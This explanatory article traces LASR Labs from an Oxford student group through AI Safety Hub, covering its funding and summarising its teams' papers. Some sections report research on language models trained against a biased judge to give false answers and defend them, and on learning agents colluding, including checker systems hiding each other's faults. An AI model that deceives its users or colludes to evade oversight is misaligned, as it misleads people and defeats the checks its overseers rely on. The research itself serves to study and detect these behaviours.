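# LASR Labs and AI Safety Hub: a London research programme in AI safety and its Oxford origins

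## From an Oxford student group to AI Safety Hub, 2022

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is a full-time research programme in London for people near the start of a career in AI safety. Participants work in teams of three or four, and each team spends about three months writing one technical paper under an experienced researcher. The next round runs in person for thirteen weeks, from 11 January to 9 April 2027. Its teams will work on questions that bear on existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that it kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The teams work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses AI safety organisations such as Apollo Research.

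LASR Labs was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs, according to an early call for applications from its organisers. AI Safety Hub, an organisation in Oxford, ran the Labs in the summer of 2023. The idea behind them dates from 2022, when a student group at Oxford University tried giving students a research project and asking an expert for only about an hour a week of their time.

### Background

Technical AI safety researchers study AI systems themselves, aiming to make them do what people intend and to notice when they do not. Some work on interpretability, which means finding out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Others test whether a model will deceive its users, or look for ways to supervise a system on tasks that humans cannot easily check. AI governance, a related field, covers laws, company policies and treaties. Most technical safety work involves the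 same daily tasks as other machine learning research, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments.

Students can learn machine learning from courses, but they mostly learn to do research from someone who already does it, and in 2022 few people had worked on AI safety long enough to teach it. In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds many small projects in this area, fund manager Caleb Parikh described SERI MATS, a programme that paired newcomers with established safety researchers in Berkeley. When it started, Parikh recalled, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with giving systems the right goals. Many of the openings were informal, and people sometimes got them by writing to a stranger or meeting someone at a conference. SERI MATS grew from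 seven mentors to fifteen by the time of the report, but it still had many more qualified applicants than places. Others studied alone, including one person to whom the same fund gave $35,625 in August 2022 for three months of independent study.

Projects that try to make it easier to enter the field are known as fieldbuilding. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of several hundred people working in AI safety, over 60% of whom named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. That is a reason to take such projects seriously, but the figure probably overstates their effect. The survey came from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and covered people who had ended up in the field. It could not count those who went through a programme and then left, or those who would have entered the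 field anyway by another route.

Newcomers usually have a paper to show at the end of a project, but some kinds of paper are much stronger evidence of good work than others. A preprint is a paper released before or without peer review. Almost anyone can post one, so it shows little more than that a team finished something. A workshop paper has passed review for a smaller event attached to a conference, where the bar is usually lower than for the conference itself. A main conference paper has passed full review for the central programme of a conference such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Machine learning researchers treat those three roughly as other scientists treat leading journals, and each rejects well over half of its submissions. AI Safety Hub (2023) set its teams the goal of producing a preprint in the style of a conference or workshop paper.

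### The student group

The Oxford group started in January 2022 and focused on technical AI safety. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, which its founders published that September, describes the group's first months. The first decision it discusses is the founders' choice to launch inside OxAI, a student AI society, rather than an effective altruism group. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, had taken an early interest in risks from AI, and its university groups were an obvious home for a new AI safety group. OxAI's members had no particular reason to care about existential risk. The society ran talks, study groups and workshops on statistical learning and AI ethics, and one of its projects generated levels for the virtual reality game Beat Saber.

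The founders thought the choice had worked. They wrote that outreach to people interested in AI drew a much larger technical audience than their earlier outreach to people interested in effective altruism or longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. They also found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without appealing to either idea. They gave no attendance figures for the earlier efforts, so the size of the difference can't be checked from their account. They acknowledged that the new audience was self-selected from people who already liked AI, and that the group lost some diversity of thought as a result.

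The group reported holding nine speaker events, which drew between 24 and 73 people each. According to its surveys, an average of 69% of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Sixty-five people signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course on AI alignment, and the organisers split them into eleven discussion groups of about six. Of those who signed up, 57% had a technical background. The 43% without one was a fairly high share for a group whose stated aim was to produce technical researchers.

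Those numbers are respectable for a group in its first year, though they count only people who came to a talk or signed up for a course. The founders did not report how many finished the course. Their only figure on what people did afterwards is that at least two participants in that summer's MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp at the research organisation Redwood Research, had never come across AI safety or effective altruism before attending the group's events in the spring. Two is a small number, but MLAB was hard to get into. The founders also thought that much of the value of the speaker events came from the friendly socials after the talks, which a large share of the audience stayed for.

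### An hour a week

After talks and a reading course, the group moved on to supervised research projects, which it called "Labs". Over the summer of 2022, the organisers matched students with AI safety researchers in Oxford who acted as mentors. The students did the research themselves, from the reading to the write-up, and each mentor put in about one hour a week.

The case for this depends on mentors being in short supply, as the SERI MATS applications suggested they were. If so, the number of people who could get research experience depended on how much of an expert's time each of them took. Saving that time would hardly matter if the field mainly lacked students or money for computing. A researcher who meets four students separately for an hour each needs four hours a week, but only one if the four share a project. Over twelve weeks, the length of the later 2023 Labs, that comes to about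 twelve hours for a whole project, which is little enough for a busy researcher to agree to.

In an hour a week, a supervisor can spot a badly designed experiment or point out that someone has already answered the question, but cannot sit beside a student and debug code. A team that sets off in the wrong direction on Tuesday may continue that way until the following Monday. The other students and the organisers have to help between meetings, and the organisers' share of that work is why an informal student activity starts to need paid staff. AI Safety Hub managed the teams itself in 2023, and LASR Labs still provides management alongside each team's supervisor.

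In assessing the first summer, the founders wrote that the model "seems effective for development and output", but their summary lists no papers from 2022 and does not give the number of projects. At that stage the claim was an impression from people who had organised the projects and seen them up close. The first projects with public results came a year later.

The founders later added a notice at the top of the account saying that they no longer endorsed everything in it and had changed their objectives and thinking significantly. They also made private a longer document that gave their reasoning and recommendations. They did not say which parts of the account they had stopped believing, but a possible clue is in a footnote, which shows that they were already reconsidering their working objective of increasing the number and quality of technical people pursuing careers in AI safety research.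 The attendance figures are unaffected, but the founders' advice to other groups, including the advice about Labs, is best read as what they thought in September 2022.

### AI Safety Hub

The student group, OxAI Safety Hub, was separate from AI Safety Hub despite the similar name. The clearest evidence is that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded them separately. It gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 (about $11,622) to support OxAI Safety Hub, which it described as a new Oxford-based group working to build the AI safety community. It gave AI Safety Hub $203,959 in two grants to cover its initial development costs and to hire several contractors for AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy described AI Safety Hub as a new organisation that would work on "movement building" in AI safety. The only staff member it named was the director, Julia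 Karbing, who held a Century Fellowship, Open Philanthropy's own award for people early in their careers.

The money also came from different budgets. Open Philanthropy made the AI Safety Hub grants under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. It made Brewer's grant under its programme for growing the effective altruism community, even though the student group's founders had deliberately launched it outside that community. Open Philanthropy apparently counted a student AI safety group as effective altruism work whichever society it belonged to.

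The student group and AI Safety Hub were therefore separate but close. The notice on the founders' account gives an "oxford" address at AI Safety Hub's web domain for questions, as if Oxford were one branch of something larger. Staff who had already graduated were working full-time to help the student group. Karbing was also raising money for Oxford students' research before Open Philanthropy began supporting AI Safety Hub in September 2022. Bergal and colleagues list a $60,000 grant to Karbing in June 2022 for paid internships in which promising Oxford students would try out supervised AI safety research. The date and purpose closely fit the first summer of Labs, although the entry does not mention Labs by name. Most likely, a professional organisation developed alongside the student group, took over its research projects, and left the talks and reading courses to the students.

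AI Safety Hub also had ambitions beyond Oxford. In 2022 it took enquiries from people who wanted to start AI safety groups at universities or in workplaces, and put them in touch with resources and other organisers. Around the middle of that year, only about sixteen university groups worldwide ran substantial AI safety activities, and about thirty did by November. Other organisations do this work now. In July 2026 Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, announced a scheme with the fieldbuilding organisation Kairos to find founders at universities without a group. They estimated that dozens of top universities could sustain a group but still lacked one.

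The Oxford student group continued after its connection with AI Safety Hub ended. In the summer of 2024 the team, by then called OxAI Safety and Governance, left the AI society and became an independent organisation, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI supports people in Oxford who already work on AI safety and introduces students to the field. It covers both governance and technical work, and holds a weekly roundtable where researchers discuss new technical work over dinner. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative* lists two grants from Open Philanthropy, £23,575 in total, for access to a shared office.

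The two Oxford bodies are distinct from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and AI Safety Hub Edinburgh, which are local groups in those cities. LASR Labs is unrelated to the UK government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership that dates from November 2024, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*.

### Money for the Labs

AI Safety Hub's early income came from fewer sources than the list of grants suggests. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's own funding in 2022, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy. Part of the $60,000 for paid internships therefore came indirectly from Open Philanthropy. Such overlap between funders was common in AI safety at the time, and it meant that AI Safety Hub had few others to turn to if one funder became less supportive of student research.

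Open Philanthropy continued to fund the Labs. It gave AI Safety Hub a further £37,359, which it valued at $47,359, for a programme to match students with mentors while they researched AI safety questions. The exchange rate of about $1.27 to the pound, a level the pound did not reach again until 2023, suggests that this grant came at least several months after the September 2022 support.

By then money was harder to find. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to work on AI risk, collapsed in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of the year, and Bergal estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. AI Safety Hub did not pay participants in its summer 2023 programme, and Open Philanthropy's £37,359 would not have covered much in wages. If the grant was meant for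 that programme, in which five teams of three to five people took part, it came to between about £1,500 and £2,500 per person for twelve weeks, before any spending on staff or computing.

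## The 2023 Labs: five unpaid teams and their papers

The 2023 Labs ran for twelve weeks over the summer, and participants could work part-time or full-time. AI Safety Hub lists 22 participants in five teams of four or five. It said it lacked the funds to pay them, but the Long-Term Future Fund supported one, Felix Hofstätter, for part of the programme (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023, *Tall Tales at Different Scales*). LASR Labs later reported that each participant got one of the projects they had rated highest.

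Charlie Griffin, one of the organisers, ran the meetings of Hofstätter's team and managed its work, and is also listed as a co-author on two of the other teams' papers.

### What a reward can express

Joar Skalse's team asked which goals a reward function can describe. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The usual kind of reward, called Markovian, depends only on the latest step. A policy's value is the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less. Most methods for learning a goal from people rely on the assumption that such a reward can capture what those people want.

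A very small example is enough to break that assumption. Suppose a system alternates between two states, is equally likely to start in either, and can take action a or b in each. The goal is to act the same way in both. Write V(ab) for the value of taking a in the first state and b in the second. Because rewards add up, V(ab) is one amount for taking a in the first state plus another for taking b in the second. V(aa) and V(bb) together contain the same four amounts as V(ab) and V(ba) together, so

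V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

No choice of rewards can make both matching policies worth more than both mixed ones, because the left side would then have to be larger than the right. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove the opposite case, where the goal is to act differently in the two states.

Other ways to specify the goal do work. A designer could give +1 for every a and −1 for every b, take the expected sum, and only then take its absolute value. Both matching policies then get the same positive score, and both mixed ones get zero. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, can express the goal directly as a rule that each action must match the one before.

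The team compared 17 such formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The team settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism with itself. The published ordering is partial, because five of the formalisms, including linear temporal logic, can each produce a ranking that none of the other four can. For example, a formula in temporal logic is either true or false of a given history, so it cannot put three fixed policies in strict order in an environment without randomness. A reward averaged over infinite time can do that, but it ignores anything that happens only at the start. AI Safety Hub described the outcome as a total ordering, which would mean that of any two formalisms, one can always express the other. It may have confused the formalisms with the policies, which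 each formalism does put in a total order.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. One of their equivalences relies on packing an infinite history into a single real number, which no computer with finite precision can do. They also consider only policies that depend only on the current state. If policies can use memory, every proof that one formalism cannot express another still holds, but some of the positive results fail. Some of the goals that Markovian rewards cannot express violate standard axioms of rational choice, which may be a reason to doubt those goals. The two-state goal does not have that problem, since a function that scores whole histories can express it. The 2023 results are proofs about reward functions, so newer models do not make them obsolete.

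### A probe for truth

Nandi Schoots's team worked on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. CCS looks inside a language model for a signal of whether a statement is true, and it can be trained without statements labelled true or false. If it worked reliably, people could compare what a model outputs with what its internal state indicates.

The method starts with a question, such as whether cats are mammals, and pairs it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The researcher feeds both versions to the model and records the activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes. The "yes" set and the "no" set are then rescaled separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe itself is a linear classifier: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a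 number between 0 and 1. Call its outputs for the two versions p⁺ and p⁻. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one output is close to zero.

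Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) show in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the probe need not put true statements on one side of a boundary and false ones on the other, because it classifies a pair only by which member scores higher, and so only by the difference between their activations. They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the outputs looked much more confident in the encoder, which reads the text, than in the decoder, which writes the answer, but the probe was right 52.3% of the time in the encoder and 97.8% in the decoder.

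To find out what CCS was optimising, the team wrote a simpler loss:

(λ − 1)D + λM.

D is the average squared gap between the two members of a pair along the probe's direction, M grows as the pairs' midpoints move away from zero, and λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Minimising this pushes the members of each pair apart while keeping the midpoints together. With a suitable λ, the directions it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is a closer match than it may seem, because separate runs of CCS reached only 0.78 with one another.

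With a different λ, the new loss was also more accurate than CCS, averaging 75.6% against 71.1%. However, the team used labelled answers to choose λ, which weakens the result because the main attraction of CCS is that it needs no labels. Random directions averaged 63.9% and a probe trained on labels 86.7%. Fry and colleagues concluded that the contrast pairs matter more than the exact formula, and the high score for random directions fits that. In a separate blog post, the team described attacks that made language models answer questions wrongly, which is the situation where such a probe would be most useful. According to AI Safety Hub, CCS lost some accuracy under these attacks but stayed relatively accurate.

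### Lying to a biased judge

A model trained on human ratings may learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. Francis Rhys Ward's team wanted to know when this amounts to deception, which Ward and colleagues had earlier defined as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Applying this definition to a language model requires deciding what the model believes, and Hofstätter and colleagues did so from its behaviour alone.

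A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. Its accepted belief is a fact that it acts as though it had observed, and it would act differently if it had observed the opposite. To test this, the team gave a model a short passage and a question about it, then reversed the passage's claim and asked again. A model that agrees with the passage both times is honest. If its answer never changes, the test is inconclusive. A model that contradicts the passage both times must be using the passage to reach the wrong answer, which the team called lying. One version of GPT-3.5 did this. It answered that apples are high in potassium after reading that they are low in it, and that they are a poor source after reading the opposite.

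The team produced such models by training them with a judge that had been taught wrong answers on one subject. It added questions about fruit, written by GPT-4, to an existing set of reading-comprehension questions. Fruit is a subject on which models have probably learned few falsehoods. The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the judge, reversing the correct labels on every fruit question. Other models learned from this judge, either by reinforcement learning, with the judge's confidence in an answer as the reward, or by imitating answers that the judge marked as true. A second judge, trained with correct labels, measured how truthful the resulting models were.

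Larger models were better at limiting their false answers to questions about fruit, and they needed fewer examples of the judge's errors to learn this. GPT-3.5 scored about equally well with the biased judge whether fruit made up 25%, 50% or 75% of its training questions, while the much smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B did far better at 75% than at 25%. Models trained only on fruit questions gave false answers about everything. Llama 2 scored 14.8% for truthfulness after this training, but 47.7% when its prompt included two correct answers on unrelated subjects. GPT-3.5 also learned to stand by false answers when a user asked if it was sure, although nobody had trained it to.

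These trends are for false answers, and the evidence that those answers were lies is weaker. The team found "many examples" of models passing the test for lying but did not report how often they did so. A simpler description is that the models learned to reverse their answers about fruit, which would not require intent to mislead. Hofstätter and colleagues acknowledged that their argument for intent was informal. They also assumed that their models could not pretend to be aligned, so the experiment does not test whether a model would behave well in training to pursue other goals later.

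Later work suggests that the effect of model size is less simple. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey, describes a study by Ward and colleagues that matches this one, and suggests that more capable models may be better at deceiving only where they know the evaluator is mistaken. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that deception on ordinary prompts tended to fall slightly as models got larger. This is compatible with the 2023 team's result, because that team trained its models against a judge that rewarded falsehoods. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines a possible remedy. When a lie detector that catches 99% of lies is used to select answers for careful review during training, undetected deception falls from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion.

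### Collusion between learning agents

Lewis Hammond's team studied collusion, in which agents benefit jointly at someone else's expense. For example, two companies that let software set their prices may end up overcharging customers even if nobody told the software to cooperate. Collusion also matters for AI safety methods that use one system to check another, since the two might learn to hide each other's faults.

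In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) defined collusion for partially observable stochastic games, in which several players act repeatedly, their actions change a shared situation, and each player sees only part of it. Earlier formal work had covered narrower settings. The team then proposed three ways to reduce collusion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by changing the game instead of the agents. In any one round of that game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation is usually the good outcome, but it becomes collusion when it harms a third party, such as the customers of two firms that keep prices high.

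The team proved that each of the three changes reduces collusion in this game, then tested the changes on agents that learned independently through Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has two players and two actions, and AI Safety Hub listed more complex games and the cost of the interventions for future work. A change that stops collusion may also stop useful cooperation, which could decide whether a regulator adopts it.

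Later research has supported the worry behind the project. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that under broad conditions Q-learning agents that train against themselves learn to cooperate. The agents do this by repeating an action that went well and switching after one that did not. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a similar definition of collusion, in which the agents earn more than they would in equilibrium while a third party does worse, and tries to remove the threat of punishment that keeps them cooperating.

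The definition itself is more contested. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects to a definition of the same form because it requires knowing exactly what each agent wants and leaves out communication, without which agents may only be coordinating rather than colluding. The first objection is serious for language models, which have no explicitly specified payoffs. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which studies such models, cites the team's paper.

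### Features that are easy to learn

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team asked which policy a model learns when several would earn the same reward in training, a question that bears on deceptive models. Lovering and colleagues had found that models trained on labelled examples tend to rely on whatever feature of the text is easiest for them to detect, even if it is a worse guide to the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning do the same.

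They used GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the model earned reward for writing positive text if the rating was above six and negative text otherwise. The word "review" also appeared before the high ratings. When it appeared only there, a model could do equally well by following the rating or the word, so the team had to test it on prompts where the two didn't match to tell which it had learned. To measure how easy a feature was to detect, the team trained a classifier to find it and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the classifier and its labels, counting features that needed fewer bits as easier.

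The easier the intended feature was relative to the misleading one, the more reward the model earned on the test prompts. The team then added training examples in which the misleading feature appeared alone. The model needed none of these to handle such cases correctly in the easiest task, but in three harder tasks they had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Results were mixed when the intended feature appeared alone, and for most tasks the extra examples did not help, so the model often learned to ignore the misleading feature without learning to use the intended one. In the hardest task, counting spaces, a model that had seen many of the extra examples seems to have learned to write negative text every time.

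Each experiment had only one misleading feature, and the team discarded runs in which training had failed to produce a good policy. The largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, which was already small in 2023. The team also used little reinforcement learning compared with the model's original training, and AI Safety Hub warned that a longer stage might teach a model undesirable concepts it did not already have. The experiments are good evidence of a bias in small models, but film reviews are very different from deception, and the results give little indication of how strong the bias would be in a current system.

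### Where the papers appeared

By the time AI Safety Hub summarised the round, three teams had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023 workshops and two had papers under review. A workshop on socially responsible language modelling accepted the papers on CCS and on easily learned features. A workshop on multi-agent security accepted the collusion paper as a spotlight.

In its call for the 2024 round, LASR Labs reported that four of the five groups had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. It did not name the ICLR paper, but only the deception and reward papers had still been under review. The reward paper is more likely, since it includes a reproducibility statement, which ICLR encourages. An acceptance at the main conference would be the round's strongest result.

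## 2024: the move to London and the first LASR Labs papers

In 2024 the Labs moved to London and became LASR Labs. The teams worked full-time and in person at the LISA office for twelve weeks, from 1 July to 20 September. Working there put them close to potential supervisors at Apollo Research. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo supervised two of the year's five papers, and Mikita Balesni, also of Apollo, co-wrote a third.

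Erin Robertson and Charlie Griffin organised the round. Griffin had managed one of the 2023 teams, and Robertson was the contact for applicants and would-be supervisors. That autumn, LASR Labs quoted a participant who credited both organisers with finding supervisors who had well-defined projects and introducing the main ideas in the first week.

Open Philanthropy gave LASR Labs £230,010 (about $288,732) for its "AI safety fellowship program", roughly six times its earlier grant for matching students with mentors. It did not say which round the money was for. The 2024 call for applications offered travel expenses and free lunch and dinner on weekdays, but no stipend. Three unpaid months in London would have been hard for anyone without savings. LASR Labs advertised the next round as paid.

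### From application form to paper

Applicants filled in a form, took a technical test and had an interview. LASR Labs asked for strong quantitative skills and some experience of machine learning. It expected successful applicants to have done some relevant research, worked with language models, spent a few years in industry or started a PhD. Despite this technical background, participants were often new to AI safety.

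Participants spent the first week studying and criticising about a dozen proposed projects, then told the organisers which they preferred. The organisers used these preferences to form teams of four, which had eleven weeks to do the research and submit a paper. The programme also offered optional coding sessions, reading groups, talks and career coaching. The only compulsory support was "accountability", which presumably meant regular checks that a team was on schedule.

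The organisers hoped that the first week would develop "research taste", a sense of which projects are likely to be worthwhile, though they acknowledged that this often takes many years. Comparing a dozen proposals probably helps newcomers see what makes a project promising. But a week is too short for them to find out whether they chose well, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have gone. The exercise also gives practice in choosing between research ideas rather than coming up with them.

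The year's five papers probably came from four teams, because the same four participants wrote both of the papers that Heimersheim supervised.

### A is for Absorption

The round's most successful paper was *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which found a fault in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. It tested whether the parts of a sparse autoencoder detect what they appear to detect. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the team.

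A language model seems to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. As a result, any single number in the activations tends to reflect several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to disentangle them. Its encoder turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get â, an approximation of a. In the simplest version, training minimises

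‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where none of the z's can be negative. The sum in brackets is called an L1 penalty. It pushes the network to describe each activation with as little total activity as possible, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Each entry in the list is a latent, and a latent fires when its number is above zero. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept that a person can name.

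Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. These texts may show that a latent fires on words beginning with S, but not whether it fires on all of them. To check that, the team needed a concept for which the right answer is always known, and it chose the first letter of a word.

The team gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activations at the new word. For each letter, the team trained a linear probe on labelled examples, then found the autoencoder latent closest to the probe in direction. It did this for hundreds of autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. None of the autoencoders did as well as the probes. Latents in the sparsest autoencoders were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in the least sparse caught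 more words but also fired on words that began with other letters.

Latent 6510 in an autoencoder for layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other latent. When the team first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. This is strong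 evidence that, for this word, the autoencoder had stored the first-letter information in the "short" latent. The team called this feature absorption.

### Why absorption happens

Suppose that "starts with S" is a direction p and "short" is a direction c, that both have length 1, and that they are at right angles. The activation for the word "short" is then p + c. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction fires both at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 before multiplying by λ. But it could instead use a single latent along (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1, and fire it at strength √2:

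√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c.

The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41. To get this lower penalty, the "S" latent must not fire on "short" but must still fire on other S-words. Encoder weights of p − c can do this. On an ordinary S-word the result is (p − c)·p = 1, so the latent fires. On "short" it is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't. Some autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead of their total strength. For them the benefit is even simpler, since one active latent replaces two.

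The paper's appendix contains a similar proof, but there the penalty falls from 2 to 1 because the combined latent uses p + c itself as a direction, which has length √2. A longer direction lowers any latent's penalty, since the latent can fire more weakly for the same effect. When all directions have length 1, absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up, reports an experiment that matches the smaller figure. The team trained an autoencoder on four artificial concepts at right angles to one another. When the concepts appeared independently, it recovered all four. When one appeared only alongside another, a single latent fired at 1.42 instead of two latents firing. When the team also varied how strongly the more general concept appeared, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all. The team called this partial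 absorption.

The same argument applies beyond spelling. Every dog is an animal, so an "animal" latent could fail to fire on dogs for the same reason. This matters for AI safety because a latent that seems to detect deception may miss some kinds of it. Such gaps would be harder to find than in spelling, because deception mostly lacks known correct answers to check against.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption as the share of the probe's correctly classified words that the main latents missed entirely and for which a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, and it occurred in every one they tested, including some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The exact rates are somewhat arbitrary because the researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The rates are probably too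 low, because the measure does not count partial absorption or cases where absorption is spread across several latents. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the place where it will write its answer.

### Attempts at a remedy

One possible fix is to make the encoder and decoder use the same weights, so that the "S" latent can't have the weights p − c in the encoder and p in the decoder. This removed absorption in the toy models, but reconstruction became worse once the concepts' directions overlapped, as they do in real models. The team had not tried it on a real language model.

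A more influential remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. In an early write-up, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima presented it as an answer to absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) then tested it on Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times, once with only the first 2,048 latents, then with progressively larger sets, and finally with all of them. The training loss adds up the five errors.

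In the example above, suppose that the smallest set includes the "S" latent but no latent for "short". If the "S" latent fires on "short", the remaining error is c, with a squared length of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is p + c, with a squared length of 2. The error is now larger when the "S" latent doesn't fire, because the early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later, more specialised ones.

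With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka version had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard design used three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because absorption is an efficient way to reconstruct activations with few latents.

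Nabeshima still found some apparent absorption in the new autoencoders, and suspected that it persisted where a general latent and a specific one were next to each other in the ordering, because few of the nested sets would separate them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that the method did not fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders. *HiPACE* (2026) gives an argument for why nesting helps, but it requires the extra assumption that the smallest set picks out the general concept.

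In late 2026 researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and absorption is now one of the standard measurements made on them. SAEBench, a common set of tests, includes it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) used SAEBench to study autoencoders on models with some weights removed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried a new design on the first-letter test and on other families of concepts, which helps answer the objection that spelling is an odd special case.

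A deeper problem is that autoencoders of different sizes divide up the same model differently. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when an autoencoder doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, and most of the others are variations on those in the smaller one. In November 2026, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* was still addressing how to tell whether two latents match. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that a latent is a basic unit of the model's computation.

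Chanin and colleagues made their discovery during the twelve-week programme and first posted their paper on 22 September 2024, two days after the programme ended. A NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI accepted it that year. On 4 December 2025 they presented it orally at the main NeurIPS conference, where only a small share of accepted papers are given oral presentations. By then they had added the toy experiments, the proof and a sixth author, Satvik Golechha.

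### Stable regions and synthetic activations

Heimersheim's team studied how a model reacts to small changes in its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer. They replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

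for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the model's final activations moved.

One pair of prompts differed only in their endings, "was very" and "was in". Between them, the model's output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. It changed much more steadily between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". The team concluded that activations fall into large stable regions, within which the output stays nearly the same, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

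The evidence for the regions is stronger than the evidence about meaning. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and sharper later in training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. The evidence for a link with meaning comes mainly from three similar and three dissimilar pairs, along with a larger analysis in the appendix, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Gemma, the family in which Chanin and colleagues studied absorption, was an exception to the pattern.

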